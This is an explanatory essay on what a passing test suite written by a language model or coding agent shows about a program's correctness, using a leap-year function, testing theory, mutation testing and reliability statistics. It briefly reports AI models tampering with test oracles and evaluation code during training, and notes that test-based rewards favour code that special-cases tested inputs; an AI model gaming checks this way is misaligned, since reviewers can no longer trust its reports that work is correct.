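# What a passing model-written test suite certifies about a program's correctness

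## Programs, tests and the claim that a pass supports

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. For most of the field's history, people wrote both the programs and the tests, but large language models now write both too. A developer asks a model for a function, and the model writes it along with some tests, runs them, and reports that they all pass. A reviewer then has to accept the function or send it back, often without the time or skill to check the code line by line.

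The situation is common. Coding agents are language models that work in a loop with compilers, test frameworks and other tools until they judge a task complete. They usually deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories. In a typical repository, 55.0% of the requests in which an agent took part changed test code, compared with 45.8% of same-sized requests that showed no trace of an agent. Developers also work on these requests and write some of the tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,882 agent-generated requests in Java and Python. Of those that changed code under test, 49.6% also changed tests.

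### Definitions and a small example

Suppose the request is for a function that answers the question "is y a leap year?" for any year y of the Gregorian calendar. The calendar's rule makes a year a leap year if it is divisible by 4, with an exception for years that are divisible by 100 but not by 400. Thus 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The model returns this:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0

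assert is_leap(2020) == True
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2025) == False
```

The function returns "true" if the remainder of y divided by 4 is zero. Each "assert" line stops the run with an error if its comparison fails. No comparison fails, and the model reports four passing tests.

The specification, S, defines what the program should do on every permitted input, and S(x) is the right answer on input x. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) treats the specification as an ideal, the true requirements of the software, and distinguishes it from any requirements document, which may contain mistakes. In the example, S is the full Gregorian rule, even if the developer typed only the words "leap year".

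A program P is correct if P(x) = S(x) for every permitted x. The function above is incorrect because it gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400, those divisible by 100 but not by 400, such as 2100, 2200 and 2300. It makes no mistakes between 1901 and 2099, so it would be correct if the specification permitted only those years. Correctness therefore depends on the specification as well as the program.

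A test is an input together with an oracle, which decides whether the output is right. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 178 publications, divides a unit test (a test of a small, separately testable piece of code) in much the same way. For a function max(a, b), the first part of the test supplies two numbers and makes the call, and the oracle checks the value that comes back. In the simplest case the oracle is an expected value o, and the test is a pair (x, o), where x is the input. A suite T is a finite set of such pairs, and a program P passes T if P(x) = o for every pair in it. The leap-year suite is T = {(2020, true), (2024, true), (2023, false), (2025, false)}.

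A single expected value is too strict when a specification allows more than one acceptable answer. Staats and colleagues describe an oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, even though the latter is accurate enough for the application. In such cases, o stands for a condition that the output must meet.

Someone has to supply o. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling right from wrong behaviour on a given input the "test oracle problem". An almanac solves it for leap years, but there may be no such reference for a payroll system or a route planner, and whoever writes the test must work out the right answer some other way. When the model or agent that wrote the program also writes the tests, it supplies the expected answers too, and these can be wrong. Chu and colleagues trace incorrect assertions to incomplete context,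 ambiguous specifications, limitations of the model and a lack of feedback from running the code. A test is valid if its oracle agrees with S. An oracle that contradicts S, by rejecting right behaviour or accepting wrong behaviour, is a false oracle.

### Two claims of different size

With this notation it is possible to write down what a pass reports and what the reviewer would like to know.

- The narrow claim: P(x) = o for every pair (x, o) in T.
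- The wide claim: P(x) = S(x) for every permitted input x.

For the leap-year function, the narrow claim about four years is true, but the wide claim about every year of the calendar is false.

Programmers often fall back on an intermediate claim, that the program is at least correct on the inputs they tried. This follows from the narrow claim only if every o in the suite agrees with S. Staats and colleagues make the point formally by defining "correct" and "correct on test t" as separate relations, neither of which mentions the oracle. A correct program is correct on every test, whatever the oracle reports. Inferring that the program was right on an input because the oracle accepted the result requires the further premise that the oracle accepts nothing wrong. Staats and colleagues think this premise is rarely true in practice, because an oracle commonly checks only some of the program's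 outputs and will miss a fault that appears in the others.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents a similar view in the context of training, where a model earns a reward when its code passes the test suite. The paper describes tests as a proxy for what the user intended. Such a proxy can accept an incorrect solution or reject a correct one.

### What even the narrow claim needs

The output "4 passed" supports the narrow claim only if the tests compared something, ran on the real code and would give the same result again, and if the tool that printed the output was in its proper state.

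A test may have no oracle. If the author had written is_leap(1900) on a line by itself, the test tool would have counted a pass, because such a test fails only if the code throws an exception. Milanese and colleagues, who point this out, found no explicit oracle in 6.4% of the test methods added by agent-supported requests and 10.6% of those added by human-authored ones. A test may also contain an assertion that never runs. Programmers call this a rotten green test, because many tools show a pass in green. In *RTj*, Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019) searched 67 popular open-source Java projects and found 427 such tests in 26 of them, years before coding agents existed. In one project, the assertion was inside a loop over a list that was always empty. In another, the test began with a check that always made it stop before it reached the assertion. A few unexecuted assertions are harmless,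 such as when a test has one set for Java 9 and another for other versions, and RTj labels those separately.

The run must also exercise the code that the reviewer will receive. Developers often replace a database or a web service with a stand-in, called a mock, so that the test is fast and does not depend on a network. A pass then counts only to the extent that the mock behaves like the thing it replaces. Suppose is_leap fetched its answer from a calendar service, and the test replaced the service with a mock that always returns "true". A pass for 2024 would show only that the function returns the answer it gets, not that the service gives the right answer. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, studied more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to a repository) from 2025. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared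 with 26% of the rest. They searched the added code for names such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", so their figures measure how common stand-ins are, not how many of them hide a fault.

A test is flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others while the code stays unchanged, so a single pass from a flaky test describes only that run. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) had two older models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, extend the test suites of four database systems, and ran the new tests 30 times each. The problem seems to be small in this one setting, where at most 0.71% of the passing tests were flaky for any combination of model and system. Most of the flaky tests (72 of 115) relied on a row order in query results that the database does not guarantee. Thirty runs have about a 99% chance of exposing a test that fails 15% of the time, but they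 can miss tests that fail less often, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the test runner, the program that executes the suite and reports the result. An author with write access can change the runner or the expected values instead of the code. *The Verification Horizon* reports that an automated review of one Qwen model's training runs flagged tampering with test oracles in 3.69% of runs and with the surrounding evaluation code in 8.25%, although the flagged runs passed less often than average. An edit to a test file is weak evidence of tampering by itself. In the experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected because the tasks asked for new tests, and an agent's version of the tests never passed when the original tests failed.

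### Two ways to miss the fault

The leap-year suite meets all of these conditions. Its assertions run and compare real outputs with expected ones, the function has no dependencies to replace, and it returns the same answer every time. All four expected values are correct. The suite misses the fault because it tests no year on which P and S differ.

It is tempting to conclude that the suite merely needs a century year. What happens next, however, depends on which year the author adds and which answer the author writes beside it:

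| Suite | Function "divisible by 4" | Correct function |
|---|---|---|
| The four original tests | passes | passes |
| With (2000, true) added | passes | passes |
| With (1900, true) added | passes | fails |
| With (1900, false) added | fails | passes |

A test on the year 2000 cannot reveal the fault, because 2000 is divisible by 400 and both functions return "true" for it. A test on 1900 can reveal it, but only if the expected answer is "false". If the expected answer is "true", the faulty function passes. An author that believes every fourth year is a leap year would write exactly this test. A correct function fails it, so someone who later repairs the code may well undo the repair.

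A suite can therefore miss a fault because it lacks the input that reveals it, or because it includes that input but its oracle accepts the wrong output. An oracle that states the wrong answer does this, but so does one that asserts only that is_leap(1900) returns either "true" or "false". Code coverage, the share of the program's lines that a suite executes, does not reveal the problem in any of these cases, because the function's body is one line and every test runs it.

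The choice of input and the choice of oracle also interact. Staats and colleagues construct a program that should output 0 at the first step and, at each later step, the number it received one step earlier. By mistake, it doubles each number before storing it. The permitted numbers are the integers from −49 to 50, so there are 100 possible one-step tests. All 100 pass if the oracle checks only the output, because the first output is 0 whatever the input. The same suite exposes the mistake if the oracle also checks the stored number. The number of tests in a suite is a poor guide to what it can catch, since even with the output-only oracle, a single randomly chosen two-step test has a 0.99 probability of finding the mistake, missing it only when the first number is 0.

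A missing input and a wrong oracle require different checks. A reader who knows the century rule can scan the four years and see that none is a century year. The reader has to consult the specification to see that "true" is the wrong answer for 1900, because the program and its tests agree on it.

### The reviewer's position

Leap years make the fault easy to see, and nobody would need a suite to judge one line of code. The harder and more usual case is a reviewer, human or model, who is the weaker party: one who could not have written the program, or cannot fully check it, and who must still decide whether to accept it. Such a reviewer would like the suite to serve as a certificate, which is something delivered with a claim that lets a weaker party check the claim. A check has completeness if an author with a true claim can get it through. It has soundness if false claims fail it, with high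 probability, whatever the author does. (Theorists of testing, including Staats and colleagues, also apply the two words to single oracles, in a different sense.)

A valid test that fails proves that a program is wrong. If is_leap(1900) returns "true" and the specification requires "false", the wide claim is false, even if the program passes on every other year. The reviewer needs to confirm that the test is valid and the failure repeatable, because a false oracle or a flaky run can fail a correct program. Passing the suite does not prove that a program is correct, even when every test is valid.

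## When a finite set of tests can prove a program correct

For some programs, a finite test suite can prove correctness, but the proof always needs further knowledge about the program, which the reviewer has to find. Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist who argued that programmers should prove their programs correct, wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". This is the best-known remark about the limits of testing, but taken literally it is too strong.

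### Dijkstra's multiplier

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) derives the remark from an argument about hardware. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Each integer can take 2^27 values, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications, or about 18 million billion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A machine that does a billion multiplications a second could finish the same check in about seven months, but it would need about 10^22 years to check all pairs of 64-bit integers.

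The circuit would therefore also perform only a tiny fraction of its possible multiplications during its lifetime. Dijkstra explains that users still need all of them to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones the machine will have to perform, and because a programmer who writes "the product of a and b" wants to reason about it without knowing the two values. The same holds for any function that other code will call, so a reviewer cares whether the function is correct for every input.

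A tester who treats the circuit as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, can only sample its behavior and may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness must take the mechanism's internal structure into account, and he thought the same of programs. This matters more for large programs, because if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly p^N, which is only about 0.37 for 100 components at 0.99 each.

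Hillel Wayne, a writer on formal methods, collects the exceptions in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. The simplest exception is a function with few enough inputs to test them all. Suppose the leap-year specification permits only the years 1 to 9999, the range of Python's standard date type. A computer can run 9,999 tests in a fraction of a second. If they all pass, the function is correct, provided that every test is valid and the function always gives the same answer for the same year.

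### Reliable and valid criteria

For larger domains, Goodenough and Gerhart proved a general theorem in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). They looked beyond the single suite to the criterion by which someone chose it, such as "execute every line at least once". Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates their definitions in logical notation. Let OK(x) mean that P(x) = S(x), and say that a suite succeeds if OK(x) holds for every input x in it. For a given program and specification, a criterion C can have two properties:

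- C is reliable if the suites that satisfy it all succeed or all fail.
- C is valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some permitted input, at least one suite that satisfies C fails.

The theorem is that if a criterion C is reliable and valid, and one suite that satisfies C succeeds, then the program is correct. "Valid" here describes the criterion, not whether a single test has the right expected answer.

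The proof is by contradiction. Let T be a suite that satisfies C and succeeds, and suppose the program is wrong on some input. Since C is valid, there is a suite T′ that satisfies C and fails. Since C is reliable, T and T′ have the same result, so T fails too. But T succeeded, so the program cannot be wrong on any input.

The function that returns "true" for every year divisible by 4 shows what each property contributes. The criterion "any years from 1901 to 2099" is reliable because every such suite passes, but it is not valid because none can expose the fault. "Any years at all" is valid because a suite may include 1900, but it is not reliable because another may contain only 2024. "At least one century year not divisible by 400" is both reliable and valid because every suite that satisfies it fails.

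OK(x) compares the output with the specification itself, so the theorem assumes a perfect oracle. It does not cover a pass that depends on a false oracle such as (1900, true). Staats and colleagues criticize early testing theory for leaving such assumptions about oracles implicit.

### Why the theorem is hard to use

Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, found a difficulty with using reliability and validity to judge a test criterion. For any given program, every criterion has at least one of the two properties, so having only one is no achievement. The survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) reports this result. If some suite that satisfies the criterion fails, the criterion is valid. If none fails, they all succeed, and the criterion is reliable.

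A criterion that is both reliable and valid is very useful, but it is hard to show that a criterion has both properties. If the program is correct, every criterion has both, even "test 2024 and nothing else". If the program is faulty, a criterion has both only if every suite that satisfies it fails. Showing that a criterion is reliable and valid therefore means showing that either the program is correct or no suite satisfying the criterion can pass. The theorem was supposed to justify that step from a pass to correctness, so establishing its premises already requires the work of a correctness proof.

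No general procedure can produce such a test set for every program. Zhu and colleagues credit William Howden with showing in 1976 that no computable criterion meets both requirements. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) gives a short argument for a closely related limit. If a procedure could produce, for any program, a finite set of inputs that distinguishes it from every program that computes something else, one could find out whether two programs always agree by generating the set for one and running both on it. No algorithm can decide this in general, so no such procedure can exist for a whole programming language.

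The properties also depend on the version of the program. Suppose the test on 1900 fails and the author changes the function so that no century year is a leap year:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0
```

This version handles 1900 correctly but not 2000. The criterion "at least one century year not divisible by 400" was reliable for the earlier version but is not for this one, because the suites {1900} and {1900, 2000} both satisfy it, yet the first succeeds and the second fails. An agent that edits its code after each failure produces a series of versions, and a proof that the criterion is reliable for one version does not carry over to the next.

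Bougé divides testing into two parts. The "transcendental part" is the proof that a criterion has the properties, and the "calculable part" is running the tests. A test report covers only the calculable part.

### Tests with a stated hypothesis

If the missing part is an assumption about the program, it helps to write the assumption down. Bernot, in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* (1991), a product of joint research with Marie-Claude Gaudel and others, does this by asking under what hypotheses the success of a suite implies correctness. He combines a set of hypotheses H about the program, a suite of test data T and an oracle, and looks for combinations that satisfy

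H + success of T ⇔ correctness.

Read from left to right, this means that a program that fits the hypotheses and passes the suite is correct, so if a faulty program passes, at least one hypothesis was false. Read from right to left, it means that every correct program fits the hypotheses and passes.

Stronger hypotheses need fewer tests. At one extreme, someone who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests, which Bernot calls the "lazy" example. At the other, someone who assumes almost nothing must test every input. For the leap-year function, with the years 1 to 9999 permitted, there are useful positions in between:

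| What the reviewer knows about the program | Tests that suffice |
|---|---|
| It is correct | none |
| Its answer depends only on whether 4, 100 and 400 divide the year | 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 |
| Its answers repeat every 400 years | any 400 consecutive years |
| It always gives the same answer for the same year | all 9,999 years |

The four-test suite applies a theorem from Geller's *Test Data as an Aid in Proving Program Correctness* (1976). Suppose a list of yes-or-no properties of the input determines both the program's output and the output the specification requires. Inputs with the same properties then form a class, and one successful test from each class proves the program correct. Divisibility by 4, 100 and 400 gives four possible classes. The suite in the original example also had four tests, but they covered only two of the classes.

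The list of classes must fit the specification as well as the program. An author who believes that leap years depend only on divisibility by 4 will see two classes, test 2023 and 2024, and get two passes. Reading the code won't expose the mistake, because the program's output does depend only on divisibility by 4 and the author's error is about the calendar.

If the classes are formed from the paths that the program takes, testing one input from each can still miss errors. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the example of a function that should return the absolute value of x but changes the sign only when x is less than −2. The tests −3 and 3 cover both paths and pass, yet the function returns −1 for −1 and −2 for −2. The slides recommend Weyuker and Ostrand's "revealing subdomains", classes in which the program is right for every input or wrong for every input, but add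 that finding them requires perfect knowledge and that testers have to approximate them. *Program Testing Complexity and Test Criteria* (1980) reports that executing every statement, branch and path falls far short of guaranteeing correctness, even for very restricted classes of programs.

A few tests, combined with a suitable argument, can prove a program correct for infinitely many inputs. Geller's example is a function F on the integers that returns x − 10 if x is greater than 100 and F(F(x + 11)) otherwise. The claim is that F returns 91 for every x up to 101. Tests confirm this for the eleven values from 91 to 101. For a smaller x, F(x) is F(F(x + 11)), and repeatedly adding 11 eventually gives a value in the tested range. F returns 91 for that value, and since 91 is also in the range, each remaining application of F returns 91 too. This is a proof by induction in which the tests replace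 part of the calculation.

Bernot describes one such hypothesis that testers often use without stating it: a program that works on all small inputs also works on large ones. For one rule about inserting a number into a sorted list, his method limits the size of the list and uses one test for each of the 24 possible orders of up to four numbers. He admits that such hypotheses may seem unreasonable, but argues that they describe what testers already do, and that testers are looking for counterexamples rather than trying to prove correctness.

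### Polynomials, machines and calendars

Three cases with a precise bound on the program show how much a hypothesis can contribute.

A function that should return the sum 1 + 2 + … + n has the right answer n(n + 1)/2, a polynomial of degree 2. If the reviewer knows that the program also computes a polynomial of degree at most 2, three tests prove it correct for every n: 0 gives 0, 1 gives 1 and 2 gives 3. In general, if the program computes a polynomial P and the right answer is a polynomial S, both of degree at most d, passing tests on d + 1 different inputs prove that P and S agree everywhere. This is because P − S also has degree at most d, and a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d is zero at no more than d points.

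This argument depends entirely on the bound. A program that computes n(n + 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2) passes the same three tests, but it has degree 3 and returns 12 for n = 3, where the right answer is 6. If the code only adds, subtracts and multiplies, without branches or loops, a reader can work out a bound on the degree from the text, provided that the arithmetic is exact. (Some interactive proofs use a related method that checks polynomials at random points and accepts a small chance of error.)

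If a program keeps information between inputs, a finite set of tests can prove it correct only when its memory has a known bound. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its current state and the input determine its output and next state. Consider a lamp controller whose button should turn the lamp alternately on and off, and suppose the reviewer knows only that the controller has at most three states. If the first four presses after a reset give the right results, the controller will always work. With only three states, it must be in the same state before two of those presses. Those two presses have the same result, so they must be two presses apart, because the results alternate. From then on the controller repeats the same on-off cycle. A controller with four states could pass all four presses and fail on the fifth.

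Tsun Chow published a general method of this kind in 1978. It applies when the specification is a machine with n states, none redundant, and the program can be reset and has at most m states, where m is at least n. The tests reach every state of the specification, try every input there, continue with every sequence of up to m − n further inputs, and end with inputs whose outputs tell the states apart. A program within the bound that passes all these tests behaves as specified on every sequence of inputs. With k possible inputs, each extra state in the bound multiplies the number of tests by about k. A single 32-bit counter gives a program more than four billion possible states, so the method suits small controllers and communication protocols better than ordinary application code.

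The Gregorian leap-year rule repeats every 400 years, because 4, 100 and 400 all divide 400. If the program's answers also repeat every 400 years, passing tests for any 400 consecutive years proves it correct. Every year y is a multiple of 400 years away from some tested year t, so P(y) = P(t) = S(t) = S(y). The function "divisible by 4" meets this condition, so the tests expose its fault. If someone adds a line to a correct function so that it returns "true" for 2100, the function no longer meets the condition, and it still passes every test from 1601 to 2000.

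### Mutation testing as a hypothesis about mistakes

The hypotheses so far concern what the program computes, but mutation testing relies on a hypothesis about the mistakes the programmer is likely to have made. A mutant is a copy of the program with a small deliberate change, such as a different number or comparison. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test produces a different output on the mutant than on the original. Zhu and colleagues define the mutation score as the percentage of mutants killed, excluding those that always behave like the original. Developers use the score to judge a suite, but the method began as a way to argue that the program is correct.

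Budd and colleagues assume that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program P that is correct or nearly so. Under this competent programmer hypothesis, either P is correct or some program in a set Φ of programs close to P is. Suppose that P passes a suite of valid tests, and that the suite kills every program in Φ that computes something different from P, meaning that each such program gives a different output from P on at least one test. Then P is correct. If it were not, some Q in Φ would be correct and would differ from P, so the suite would kill Q. But P is right on every test, so Q would be wrong on the test that killed it and could not be correct.

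Φ usually contains too many programs to try them all. Practitioners therefore generate only simple mutants, often with one change each, and assume that test data that kills these also kills the more complicated ones. Budd and colleagues call this the coupling effect. They treat whether it holds as a separate question for each class of programs, and prove that it does for two restricted classes.

One class consists of decision tables, in which each rule lists the conditions under which the program takes certain actions and marks irrelevant conditions "don't care". Each simple mutant replaces one "don't care" with "yes" or "no", so there are at most two mutants per entry. With 20 conditions and 10 rules, at most 400 tests are needed to kill them all, compared with more than a million combinations of conditions. Tests that kill all the mutants and exercise every rule distinguish the table from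 every table with the same conditions and actions that computes something different. The theorem requires that the rules never overlap, cover every case and all have different actions. Budd and colleagues show that the last requirement matters by giving two tables that break it. The tables agree on eight inputs that kill all the mutants of one table, but they differ on another input.

The other class consists of LISP programs that only take lists apart and put the pieces together, without branches or loops. If two such programs do no unnecessary work and give the same output on a single input whose elements are all different, they give the same output on every input. One test is enough because each element in the output could have come from only one place in the input.

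By contrast, mutation testing is misleading for the function "divisible by 4". Changing 4 to 3 or 5, "==" to "!=", or 0 to 1 makes at least one of the four original tests fail. Changing 4 to 2 does not, because no tested year leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, but the extra test (2022, false) catches that change. The suite now kills all five mutants, yet the function still wrongly calls 1900 a leap year. Correcting it requires adding the century rule and its exception, which no single change to a number or a comparison can do. The competent programmer hypothesis is therefore false for this function if Φ contains only such changes.

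### Who vouches for the hypothesis

A reviewer who uses any of these proofs needs a better reason to believe its hypothesis than the author's assurance, because an author that is wrong about its program can also be wrong about the program's period or number of states. A check that depends on the author's word is not sound in the sense that a certificate requires.

Some hypotheses are facts about the program's text, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it. Anyone who can read the leap-year function can see that its result depends only on the year's remainder on division by 4, and therefore repeats every four years. In a longer program, a reviewer may not be able to see this kind of fact by reading. The author can instead supply a formal proof of the hypothesis for a small, trusted program to check. The reviewer can also restrict the form of the answer, for example to a decision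 table that a trusted interpreter will run. A tool can then check whether rules overlap or share the same actions, and the author cannot hide a special case in a loop or a counter.

Without such a check, assuming that a program behaves uniformly is risky. Bernot describes a faulty stack, a data structure in which the last element added is the first to come off. The program counts the elements added since the last removal, and when the count is exactly one, a request for the top element returns the stack's height instead. A natural way to compare two stacks, checking their heights and then reading and removing one element after another, misses the fault because it never brings the count to one. Code from a model calls for further caution because training that rewards a model for passing tests also rewards code that treats the tested inputs as special cases. Such code violates any hypothesis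 that extends results from tested inputs to the rest.

The expected answers also need a source. A suite that tests 400 consecutive years needs 400 of them, and an author that has the rule wrong will probably generate them by the same wrong rule. Geller warns that when a program fills in a large table, whoever writes out the table again as a specification is likely to repeat the program's errors, and the proof then adds no assurance. Formal proof does not remove the problem. Wayne points out that it establishes that a program conforms to a written specification, and he found that the specification in his own example was wrong for some lists with repeated elements. Someone who knows what the program is for has to vouch for the expected answers or the specification.

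The competent programmer hypothesis is the hardest to check, because it concerns how the program's author makes mistakes. It fits slips such as writing "<" for "<=", which leave the program one small change away from a correct one, but not a misunderstanding of the task, which can produce tidy code that is far from correct. Budd and colleagues explicitly assume a programmer who understands the task well. To apply the hypothesis to a model, a reviewer would have to collect the model's faulty programs on similar tasks and measure how far each is from the nearest correct version. Even if most were close, the next program might not be, so the reviewer would have an estimate of the risk but no proof.

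## What randomly drawn tests say about the failure rate

A reviewer can estimate how often a program fails without knowing anything about its code, as long as the test inputs are drawn at random. The estimate gives an upper bound on the failure rate, with a known risk that the true rate is higher, but it cannot prove the program correct.

### From n passes to a failure rate

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on a share p of its inputs. It passes a test on a randomly drawn input with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, it passes n tests with probability (1 − p)^n.

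A leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 is wrong for 3 of every 400 years, so its failure rate p is 0.75%. Tests on four random years would all miss the fault with probability 0.97, and tests on 100 random years would still miss it with probability 0.9925^100, or about 0.47. To have a 95% chance of catching it, a suite would need to test 398 random years.

The reviewer knows n, the number of random tests run, and wants an upper limit on p, the failure rate. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a value close to 3/n when n is above about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule of three therefore states that if n random tests all pass, p is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A hundred passes limit p to about 3%, and 3,000 passes limit it to 0.1%.

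Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence here means the program would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test if p were above the limit. The probability that p is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe before the tests.

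Engineers have used this calculation for a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. The target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands, where a demand is a set of sensor readings that requires a shutdown (Littlewood and Wright, 1997, *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*). A run of 4,603 demands without a failure gives 99% confidence that the system meets this target, and the operating company agreed to run 5,000.

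A program that always returns the same answer to the same input can still have a probability of failure, because the inputs it receives from its surroundings vary randomly. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that the software itself is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. The probability p describes how often those inputs trigger a fault.

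### Adding what the reviewer already believes

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each value of p was before testing, and updates it with the test results. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives Bayesian formulas that combine the results of random tests, prior assumptions and information about the inputs.

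The simplest prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n passes, the probability that p exceeds some value b is then (1 − b)^(n+1). The required number of passes hardly changes (Littlewood and Wright's 4,603 demands become 4,602), but the result is now a direct probability statement about p. Under the same prior, the next m random tests all pass with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so a program that has passed 100 tests has about an even chance of passing another 100.

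This prior gives no weight to p being exactly zero, so it underrates a program that may well be perfect. A reviewer might instead believe that the program has a 50% chance of being correct, but have no idea how often it fails if it isn't. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how to find the worst case among all the priors that fit such a partial belief. Here, the method gives a probability of at least 83% that a program that has passed 100 tests will pass the next 100. In the worst case, the failure rate if the program is faulty is about 0.9%, which is close to the rate for the leap-year fault. A fault with that rate escapes 100 tests fairly often but is still common enough to show up in the next 100.

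The 50% also needs evidence, and a track record can supply only some. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that, with no prior information, n successes in n earlier projects justify an expected success rate of only (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a model had written ten programs, all correct, the probability that its next one is correct would be 11/12. Even this assumes that the new task resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

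### Failure rates too low to test

The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so testing can't be the only evidence that a program meets the most demanding requirements. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system whose allowed probability of failure is 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for about 10^10 hours on average before failing, which is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

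Even with Bayesian methods, showing that a program very rarely fails takes either very long testing or strong prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for some time without failing can expect an even chance that it will run for as long again. To expect an even chance of 10^9 hours without failure, that observer must first see 10^9 hours of failure-free testing. An observer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must almost believe in the million hours before testing starts.

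A function like is_leap is much easier to test, because a computer can quickly run it on millions of year values, and three million passes would limit p to one in a million. Butler and Finelli acknowledge such exceptions. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at their target rate falls to 16 days. They add that a tester must also check each answer, which often takes much longer than running the program.

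This point matters more now that computing is cheap. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They write that extensive simulated testing has become feasible, but that doubts about the test oracle and the surrounding test software then limit confidence. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle repeats the program's mistake, even a billion passing tests don't reduce that chance.

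### The operational profile

The distribution of inputs that a program meets in use is its operational profile. The failure rate p belongs to the program and the profile together, so the same function can have very different failure rates:

| Source of the years | Failure rate of "divisible by 4" | Random tests for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9999, all equally likely | 0.75% | 398 |
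| 1801 to 2000, all equally likely | 0.5% | 598 |
| 1950 to 2050, all equally likely | 0 | no number is enough |
| 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2000, all equally likely | 75% | 3 |
| An attacker who always enters 1900 | 100% | 1 |

The function might pass tests on a million random birthdays of living people, and it would then serve an application that handles only such dates. Those tests would not show that it works for a historian who reuses it on nineteenth-century dates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that the reliability of one operating system varies greatly from site to site, and that nobody could yet use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another.

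If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. Suppose the reviewer draws years evenly from 1 to 9999, but users enter only years from 1950 to 2050, each equally often. Each of those 101 years is 99 times as likely in use as in testing, so bounding the failure rate in use at 1% takes about 29,700 passing tests, compared with 300 if the reviewer had drawn only from those years.

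A low p gives little assurance about rare or hostile inputs. An attacker needs only one input that the program gets wrong, and can enter it every time. To rule out a single wrong year between 1 and 9999 with 95% confidence, the reviewer would need about 30,000 random draws, three times as many as it would take to test every year once.

In the reactor case, the operating company owned a simulator that all parties agreed produced realistic demands. A reviewer of a newly written function rarely has anything similar and must guess the operational profile. Hamlet (1985) distrusted such guesses, and in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* he proposed a theory for calculating how many tests are needed for a given probability of correctness without an operational distribution.

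### When the author controls the tests

The (1 − p)^n calculation makes three assumptions:

- Chance selects each input from the stated distribution, independently of the other inputs and of the program.
- The oracle is right about every input drawn.
- The program is final before anyone draws the inputs.

Even a careful tester can violate the first assumption. A suite that draws one year at random and then checks every date in it contains over 360 tests but only one draw. Programs that keep information between inputs may also fail in clusters. Salako and Zhao model this with a second number, the probability that one failure follows another. If that probability is 90%, a program with a 0.75% failure rate passes 100 tests in a row with probability 0.92, compared with 0.47 if the tests were independent. They warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". *Demonstrating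 Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that, when prior evidence is weak, a longer run without failures can lower a cautious assessor's confidence, since strongly clustered results would also produce such runs.

An author that picks the inputs removes the chance element altogether. It could write 1,000 tests on years from 1950 to 2050, and the faulty function would pass them all. A thousand years drawn evenly from 1 to 9999 would have let it through with a probability of about 0.0005. This is no argument against choosing tests by hand, because a tester who suspects century years can find the fault with one test on 1900. It means only that nobody can put the number of hand-picked tests into the formula and read off a failure rate. (Interactive proofs use random challenges partly for this reason, since the claimant may be dishonest.)

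Random inputs also do not correct a wrong oracle. If the author uses the same wrong rule in the program and in the expected answers, the program passes for every year drawn.

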